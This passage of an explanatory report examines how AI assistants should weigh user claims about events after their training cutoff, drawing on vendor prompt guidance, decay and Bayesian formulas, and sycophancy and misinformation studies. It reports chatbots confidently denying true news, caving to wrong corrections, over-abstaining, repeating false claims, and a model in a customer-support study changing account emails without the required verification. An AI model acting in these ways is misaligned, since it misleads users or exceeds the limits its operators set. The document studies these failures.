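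Developers may not realize that they have to supply the date. In the forum thread *Gemini api 2.5 flash does old web search*, a developer complained that Gemini claimed the 2025 Super Bowl had not happened yet. Someone suggested adding the date to the system instructions but wasn't sure whether Google already did so. tanaikech (2025) tested this with Gemini 2.5 Flash in *Importance of Time Information in Gemini and Current Time Handling*. Through Google's API, which developers use to build products on its models, Gemini replied that it had no way of knowing the date, so tanaikech added it to the system instructions. The test was small, used an old model, and covered only whether Gemini can give the date.

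Google Cloud warns that Gemini may fall back on its training data and recommends declaring the supplied text the only source of truth. In its suggested wording, any detail missing from that text "must be considered **completely untruthful**", although the model is also told to reply that the information is not available.

This could work well for an assistant that answers questions from a product manual. In a general chat, it would repeat the mistake of the citation checkers that treated a missing database entry as proof that a citation was fake. If a user mentioned a new law that wasn't in the supplied text, the model would have to treat the law as false unless it counted the user's message as part of that text. A developer who wants to stop a model from relying on old training data could say so without adding that everything outside the supplied text is false.

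Google Cloud also has a more promising suggestion for cases where a model may be unable to open a web page. The developer should tell it to check first that it can, and to stop and reply "No Info" if it can't. ChatGPT failed to open Abernathy's link about Cheney's death and then asserted that there was no credible evidence of the death. An instruction like this might have led it to reply "No Info" instead of judging whether the death had happened.

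Google's guides also differ on where to put such instructions. The Google Cloud guide recommends putting the most important restrictions at the end, because the model may ignore prohibitions that come too early in a complex request. The other guide recommends putting essential rules in the system instructions or at the very beginning of the user's prompt. Neither guide gives figures to support its advice.

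### OpenAI's guidance

OpenAI's public guidance is less specific than Anthropic's. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, includes general principles about expressing uncertainty and not flattering users, but they don't specify what ChatGPT should do when a user mentions an event from after its cutoff. A model can express uncertainty only if it recognizes it, and ChatGPT told Earp without hedging that Machado had not won. The principle against flattery might even lead a model to repeat a wrong correction when it should accept what the user said.

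OpenAI publishes cutoff dates. *LLM Knowledge Cutoff Dates (Every Major Model Fact-Checked, June 2026)* lists 1 December 2025 for GPT-5.5, which came out on 23 April 2026. It also lists web search and file search as sources of newer information. Developers can put the cutoff date in their prompts, but they have to write their own instructions for handling claims about later events.

### Do the instructions work?

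Anthropic's prompt pages show what the company wants Claude to do, but they contain no test results showing how often Claude does it. Claude was one of the assistants that did not get WIRED's question about Maduro wrong. That fits the instructions, but a single answer is weak evidence, and Claude may have searched for it.

In the closest measurement, Kim and colleagues tested a cutoff reminder for citation checkers. The reminder worked roughly as intended only for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and it made some other models abstain far too often. They didn't test Anthropic's wording, which should cause less needless abstention because it gives the actual date and limits the rule to later claims.

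The LLMLagBench results also showed that models vary widely in how well they follow a simple instruction to admit ignorance. An instruction that works for Claude may therefore do little for another model.

Changes to a prompt are weak evidence too. Anthropic removed the line about the president from Opus 4.7's prompt, which suggests that the model no longer needed it, but companies sometimes remove an instruction too early. Willison noted that Anthropic had also removed a ban on the words "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward" from that prompt, presumably because the model no longer overused them. The ban returned in the prompts for Opus 5 and Fable 5.1.

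Anthropic says its published prompts apply to Claude's website and apps but not to its API. Products that other companies build on Claude therefore lack the cutoff paragraph unless their developers add one. Researchers could test Anthropic's wording fairly easily by running the same model through the API with and without the paragraph, with search turned off.

A useful test would include true and false claims about events after the cutoff, and some about older events. If the paragraph works, Claude should deny fewer of the true recent claims without accepting more of the false ones, and it should keep correcting errors about events it knows well. The researcher could also leave the date out of some claims, as people usually do, to see whether Claude still recognizes them as recent.

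## How an assistant should decide whom to believe

When a user reports something an assistant doesn't know, the assistant can follow Anthropic's rule and neither confirm nor deny it. It can also take the user's word, search before answering, or work from the user's statement while marking it as unverified. Each of these policies is right for some conversations.

### The best case for each policy

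Taking the user's word is the quickest policy, and it is reasonable because people usually mention a recent fact after reading about it or while working with it. A programmer looking at a version number on their screen is a better source for it than any model. But this policy would also lead models to accept users' mistakes, and models already give up correct answers too easily under pressure.

An assistant that abstains doesn't have to estimate how reliable the user is, and it asserts nothing false. Abstaining is the best policy when someone will rely on the assistant's confirmation and the assistant can't check the claim.

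Searching is the only one of the four that brings in new evidence, but it takes time and may find nothing in the first minutes after an event.

An assistant can work from a user's unverified statement without vouching for it. If a user asks for a letter to PayPal's new chief executive, Enrique Lores, an assistant without search can address it to Lores and add that it couldn't confirm the appointment. The warning has to be easy to see. In the NPR and NewsGuard test that Huo describes, Meta AI attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers to the French magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. Meta AI mentioned that it had found no official confirmation, but only in the sixth paragraph.

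The choice depends on how likely the user is to be right and on what a mistake would cost.

### How quickly a remembered fact ages

The formula for a missing memory applies to events absent from a model's training data, so facts the model did learn, such as who holds an office, need a different calculation.

Suppose a fact changes *r* times a year on average, and *g* years have passed since the model's cutoff. Divide that gap into *n* short periods. The chance of a change in each one is about *rg*/*n*, so the chance of no change in any of them is (1 − *rg*/*n*)<sup>*n*</sup>. As the periods get shorter, this approaches

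chance that the fact still holds = e<sup>−*rg*</sup>.

The table uses illustrative rates and a gap of ten months.

| Remembered fact | Changes per year | Chance that it still holds | Time until the chance falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest version of a busy software library | 6 | 0.7% | 6 weeks |
| Price of a product | 2 | 19% | 4 months |
| Holder of an office that changes hands every five years | 0.2 | 85% | 3½ years |
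| A person's birthplace | 0 | 100% | Never |

A model that remembers version 7 as the latest therefore has almost no reason to doubt a user who mentions a later one. The formula shows only that the model's number is probably out of date, not that the user's number is right.

The gap should start at the effective cutoff for the subject. If that date was 22 months ago, the 85% for the officeholder falls to 69%.

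Zhang and Choi (2023) used a similar idea in *Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts*. They trained a small model to predict how long a fact would last, then multiplied a question-answering system's confidence by the chance that the fact had outlasted the gap. For one system, this halved the average difference between its confidence and its accuracy. The rate for the office also seems realistic given their data, since nearly half of the answers to their 322 test questions changed between 2018 and 2021, or about one change per question every four and a half years.

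They also tried searching only when a fact was at least 50% likely to have changed. The combined system consulted a newer copy of Wikipedia for 46% of the questions and answered 20.5% correctly, compared with 19.6% for a system that always consulted it. The difference is only about three questions, so the main benefit was fewer searches. A fixed threshold of 50% would be too high for important facts, since even a 15% chance that a country has a new president is reason enough to look it up.

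More recent work also discounts different facts at different rates as they age. *Chronofy* (2026) reduces the weight of stored information exponentially with age, at a rate that depends on the type of fact. *Not All Memories Age the Same* (2026) recommends learning these rates from how often new values replace old ones. It treats a repeated value, such as a second blood pressure reading of 120/80, as confirmation that the value is still current.

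The formula assumes that a change is equally likely at any time, which is badly wrong for scheduled events. ChatGPT's cutoff was about four months before Earp asked about the Nobel Peace Prize. With one new winner a year, the formula gives a 70% chance that the latest winner in ChatGPT's training data was still the most recent. The true chance was close to zero, because the October announcement fell within those four months. For prizes, elections and annual software releases, assistants should use the scheduled dates instead.

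Zhang and Choi mention two other weaknesses of their method, which also apply here. It ignores when the current answer became true, although a leader near the end of a term is more likely to be replaced. The rate at which an answer changes can also shift over time, as it has for the world's tallest building.

### Adding the user's statement

For the office that changes hands every five years, the chance of a new holder after ten months is about 15%, or odds of 0.18 to 1. Suppose a user who mentions the office would name a new holder 95% of the time after a change and 1% of the time without one. If a user does name a new holder, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by 95, the ratio of those two percentages. This gives odds of about 17 to 1, or a probability of about 95%, that the office has changed hands.

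A model can therefore be right to rely on its memory at first and to abandon it after reading the user's message. If it denies the change because its earlier confidence in the old name was 85%, it ignores the evidence the user provided.

The result depends heavily on how often users name a new holder when nothing has changed. The other numbers are the same throughout the table.

| Situation | Chance of naming a new holder without a change | Probability of a change |
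|---|---|---|
| The user follows the news | 1% | 95% |
| The user is careless or may be joking | 5% | 78% |
| A convincing hoax is circulating | 20% | 46% |
| The user is testing the assistant and would make the claim anyway | 95% | 15% |

In the last row, the statement is not evidence, so the probability doesn't change. The same is true when a user wants a screenshot of the assistant confirming a lie. A hoax also means that people's mistakes aren't independent. Ten users who have read the same false post are little better evidence than one, and a user who pastes in the post adds no evidence beyond their own statement.

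Leading questions are harder to judge. Half of the questions in Huo's account assumed that a false story was true. One asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had shelled, and all the chatbots rejected that premise. But Earp's question about why Machado had won the Nobel Prize has the same form, and its premise was true, so an assistant can't tell from the form whether to object and needs evidence about the event.

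*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) recommends judging a change of mind by the evidence available at the time, whether or not the new answer turns out to be right. By that standard, ChatGPT should have leaned towards the *New York Times* even if the newspaper had later printed a correction. The paper treats Bayes' rule as an ideal whose inputs are usually unknown, and the true values of the 95% and 1% above are unknown too. *BASIL* (2025) partly avoids this problem by using a model's own starting probabilities to calculate how far new evidence should move them. A model could pass that test with probabilities that are consistent but inaccurate.

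### What each mistake costs

A wrong correction can mislead users as well as irritate them. Earp was unusually persistent, and even he came to doubt his own memory. He usually asks ChatGPT for a quick overview and turns to primary sources only if something important depends on the answer. Someone who did the same but gave up after the first denial would have come away misinformed.

The opposite error, agreeing too readily, can make a user too certain of a false belief. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes a user who shares a theory with a chatbot and receives examples chosen to fit it. The user takes them for independent evidence and becomes more confident, even if they reason perfectly. Agreement about the news can have the same effect. If someone is 60% sure of a rumour and thinks the assistant is nine times as likely to confirm a true claim as a false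 one, its confirmation raises their confidence to 93%. If the assistant only repeated what they had told it, their confidence should have stayed at 60%.

Let *p* be the probability that the user is right, *W* the cost of a wrong correction and *F* the cost of accepting a false statement. Denying the statement has an expected cost of *pW*, and accepting it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*F*. Accepting is therefore better than denying when

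*p* > *F* / (*F* + *W*).

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If accepting a falsehood is 20 times as bad, the threshold is just over 95%, and the user's statement about the officeholder falls slightly short. Denying the statement still isn't a good choice, because the assistant can wait until someone has checked it. The table assigns a loss of 1 to a wrong correction and assumes a loss of 0.1 for checking.

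| Cost of accepting a falsehood | Expected cost of accepting | Expected cost of denying | Cost of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.1 |
| 20 | 1.10 | 0.95 | 0.1 |

The assistant should accept the new name in casual conversation but check before sending confidential papers to that person. Whether someone can undo the action matters as much as the subject, because a mistake in a draft does far less harm than the same mistake in a letter already sent.

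High stakes aren't always a reason to doubt the user. If a patient mentions that a manufacturer has recalled their medicine, wrongly denying the recall could lead them to keep taking it, while wrongly accepting it could lead them to stop a treatment they need. An assistant that can't check should neither confirm nor deny the recall, and should tell the patient to call a pharmacist before the next dose.

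Models can apply a stricter standard to actions than to answers. Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation?*, had seven models act as customer-support agents that were allowed to change an account's email address only after the system had verified the user. Five never made the change without verification, including some that readily abandoned correct answers in conversation. Ministral 3B, a small model, broke the rule 58 times, 45 of them after the user claimed authority. The scenarios were simple and artificial, but the results suggest that a developer can let an assistant discuss an unverified claim freely and still require proof before it acts.

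### Telling good corrections from bad ones

All of this assumes that a model can respond differently to users who are right and users who are wrong. Basta and colleagues measured this ability separately from a model's general tendency to give way. They chose questions that each model consistently got right or consistently got wrong. Then, using the same wording each time, they pushed the model towards the wrong answer on questions it got right and towards the right answer on questions it got wrong.

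Let *H* be the share of right corrections a model accepts, *A* the share of wrong ones it accepts, and *z* the function that converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. Then

discrimination = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*A*)

readiness to give way = ½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*A*)].

The researchers reverse the sign of the second measure. A model that accepts 84% of right corrections and 16% of wrong ones scores about 2 for discrimination. A model that accepts 98% of right corrections and 50% of wrong ones gets about the same score, although it accepts corrections far more often.

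The two GPT-6 models scored 1.5 to 1.8 for discrimination and gave way to users who were wrong at most 25% of the time. The Ministral and DeepSeek models scored below 0.9. Llama 3.3 70B gave way at least 96% of the time, whether the user was right or wrong.

When told to change its answer only for good reasons, Llama accepted far fewer wrong claims from supposed experts (11%, down from 97%), but also far fewer right ones (38%, down from 99%). With the same kind of instruction, GPT-6 Luna changed its answers less often but got no better at telling right claims from wrong ones. For recent news, an instruction like this could cause more wrong corrections, because the model would also reject true reports it can't confirm. Basta and colleagues conclude that models probably need ways to verify claims, which is a strong argument for giving them search.

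A reference the model can't open is a poor substitute for one it can read. When users cited a textbook, five of the seven models accepted corrections more readily and four became worse at telling right corrections from wrong ones, even though the books were real when the user was right and invented when the user was wrong. The questions covered subjects such as law, science and mathematics, so the results may not apply to news.

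Shapira and colleagues found a similar trade-off between models. Claude Opus 5 adopted users' answers 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. When an apparently reliable source gave the answer, the rates were 27% and 98%. Opus was much harder to mislead but also much harder to correct. In two smaller models, the researchers disabled 1,000 of the weights that supported deference to users, and the models became less responsive to reliable sources too.

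The models followed a source more often when the prompt described it as having a better record of accuracy. They can respond to the quality of evidence, so developers may get better results by describing how reliable a source is than by telling a model to be more or less trusting in general.

### Three messages

Suppose a programmer writes that they have upgraded a library to version 12 and their old configuration file no longer loads. The model's training data stops at version 7. At six releases a year, about five new versions would come out in ten months, so version 12 is plausible. Without search, the model could reply, "Version 12 is newer than the versions in my training data, and the file format may have changed. Could you paste the error message and any upgrade notes? Meanwhile, I'll check the file for mistakes that would matter in any version."

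If the assistant can search, it should open the official release notes for version 12, base its fix on them and, if possible, run the code. If the notes stop at version 11, it should ask the programmer to print the installed version number instead of arguing about whether version 12 exists. Printing the number takes seconds and would reveal a typing mistake.

A reported death needs more care. Suppose a user writes that a certain novelist has died and asks which of her books to read first. If people of her age die at a rate of 5% a year, the chance that she has died in the ten months since the cutoff is about 4%. With the same assumptions about the user as before, the user's statement raises that chance to 80%. If a hoax makes false reports ten times as common, the chance rises to only 29%.

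The book recommendation doesn't depend on whether she has died, so an assistant without search could reply: "I'm sorry to hear that. I can't check recent news here, but her first novel is a good place to start." If the user wanted a tribute to publish, the assistant could draft one and add a note at the top to confirm the death before posting it.

An assistant with search should confirm the death if reliable reports do, and link to one. If it finds nothing on the same day, it could reply, "I haven't found a report yet, but the news may be too recent." After several days without a report about a famous writer, it should be more doubtful and ask where the user saw the news. It should contradict the user only if it has good evidence that she is alive, such as an interview recorded after the supposed death. Search products can also report deaths that didn't happen. Tom's Guide's *DuckDuckGo's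 AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies* describes one case. An assistant should therefore read the news reports rather than rely on another AI's summary.

Suppose an office manager writes, "These laptops are $900 now. Order 20 if the total is under $20,000." The price in the model's training data is $1,100, which would put the order over budget. But if the price changes twice a year, that figure has only a 19% chance of still being right, so the model shouldn't use it to contradict the manager.

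Without search, the assistant could reply: "At $900 each, 20 laptops cost $18,000, which is within your budget. I can't see the current price, so I haven't ordered them. The total must stay under $20,000, including tax and delivery." This reply is more useful than a debate about the old price because it gives the manager the limit that determines whether the purchase can go ahead.

An assistant with search should read the price on the seller's own page. If it can also place orders, it should check the total at checkout and stop if that is $20,000 or more. The manager has already authorised the purchase on that condition, so asking again would add little if the total is clearly within the limit. If the assistant can order but can't see the total, it should leave the order to the manager.

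### Is abstention evasive?

Abstention can be evasive. When Zhang and Choi tested GPT-4 in 2023, it declined to answer 86% of their questions. It declined 95% of those whose answers had changed since 2018, but also 79% of those whose answers hadn't.

The objection is weaker when the assistant abstains only on the point it can't check. In the novelist example, it declines to confirm the death but still recommends a book. It also shouldn't give every claim the same neutral reply. If it thinks a new appointment is 95% likely, "That's probably right, though I can't confirm it" is more informative than "I can't know either way."

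### Does trusting users spread rumours?

NewsGuard's tests partly support this objection. *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (NewsGuard, 2025) reports that ten leading chatbots declined to answer 31% of news prompts in August 2024 and none a year later, while the share of responses that repeated a false claim rose from 18% to 35%. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) notes that answering more often and searching the web also made the chatbots more useful for some prompts.

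Fewer refusals explain only part of the rise. In 2024, the chatbots repeated falsehoods in 18 of every 69 responses that gave an answer, so answering everything at that rate would have produced a total of 26%, not 35%. NewsGuard blames much of the increase on unreliable websites that the chatbots found by searching. The claims tested may also have differed between the two years, and the questions that chatbots once declined may have been harder. A newer audit, NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026), found that 11 chatbots repeated false claims a little over 28% of the time.

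These tests contain only false claims, so they show the danger of accepting claims too easily but not the cost of rejecting true ones.

The danger is greatest when an assistant's answer reaches other people or accuses someone. A private conversation about a rumoured software release does little harm, even if the rumour is false. A social media post naming a suspect in a shooting could ruin an innocent person's life, and deleting it may not undo the damage. An assistant shouldn't write that post on a user's word alone. Marking the claim as unverified isn't enough, because people can remove the note before they share the text.

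### Judging a claim by how it persuades

An assistant that can't search might still recognise some rumours by their wording. Guo, Ye and colleagues tested this in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (15 October 2026). They analysed 214,646 fact-checked claims in 51 languages and sorted the persuasive techniques in them into 13 groups, such as appeals to authority and appeals to fear. Conspiracy theories, fear and fabricated information tended to appear together.

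The researchers then asked GPT-4o-mini to rate 280 claims about events after its October 2023 cutoff. GPT-4o had written the 240 false ones, and the researchers had compiled the 40 true ones from news outlets and official sources. For each rating, the model played one of 50 American adults and scored how believable the claim was from 1 to 7. The table shows how much higher it rated true claims than false ones after different briefings.

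| Briefing | Average gap between true and false claims |
|---|---|
| None | 0.77 |
| Prompt to consider accuracy | 0.77 |
| Reminder that persuasive wording doesn't make a claim false | 1.00 |
| Guide to persuasive techniques | 1.61 |
| Guide and reminder | 2.06 |

With the guide and the reminder, the average rating of false claims fell from 3.25 to 2.63, and that of true claims rose from 4.03 to 4.69. A fix for wrong corrections should have this effect, whereas general suspicion would have lowered both ratings. Most of the improvement came from the guide, which raised the chance that the model would rank a true claim above a false one from 68% to just over 80%. Adding the reminder barely changed that figure.

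The reminder mattered much more for Gemini 2.5 Flash. On claims the model reported no knowledge of, the guide alone cut the gap from 0.88 to 0.44, because it made the model more suspicious of true claims but not of false ones. Adding the reminder widened the gap to 1.96. A developer who teaches a model to spot manipulation without the reminder could therefore make it reject more real news.

People benefited less. Among 749 American adults, the full briefing widened the average gap by 0.23 points compared with no briefing, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gap widened by 0.42 points on claims about unfamiliar topics, and belief in true claims stayed the same. People who received the guide were less likely to finish the experiment, so those who remained may have been more motivated.

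An important limitation of the results for the models is that all the false claims came from an AI model and the true ones from news and official sources, so the briefing may have helped partly by drawing attention to differences in style. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested the method on false claims written by people. The method would also help less with the short, plain statements that users often make. For example, "Machado won the Nobel Peace Prize" contains no appeal to fear or hint of a conspiracy, and it would sound just as believable with the wrong name.
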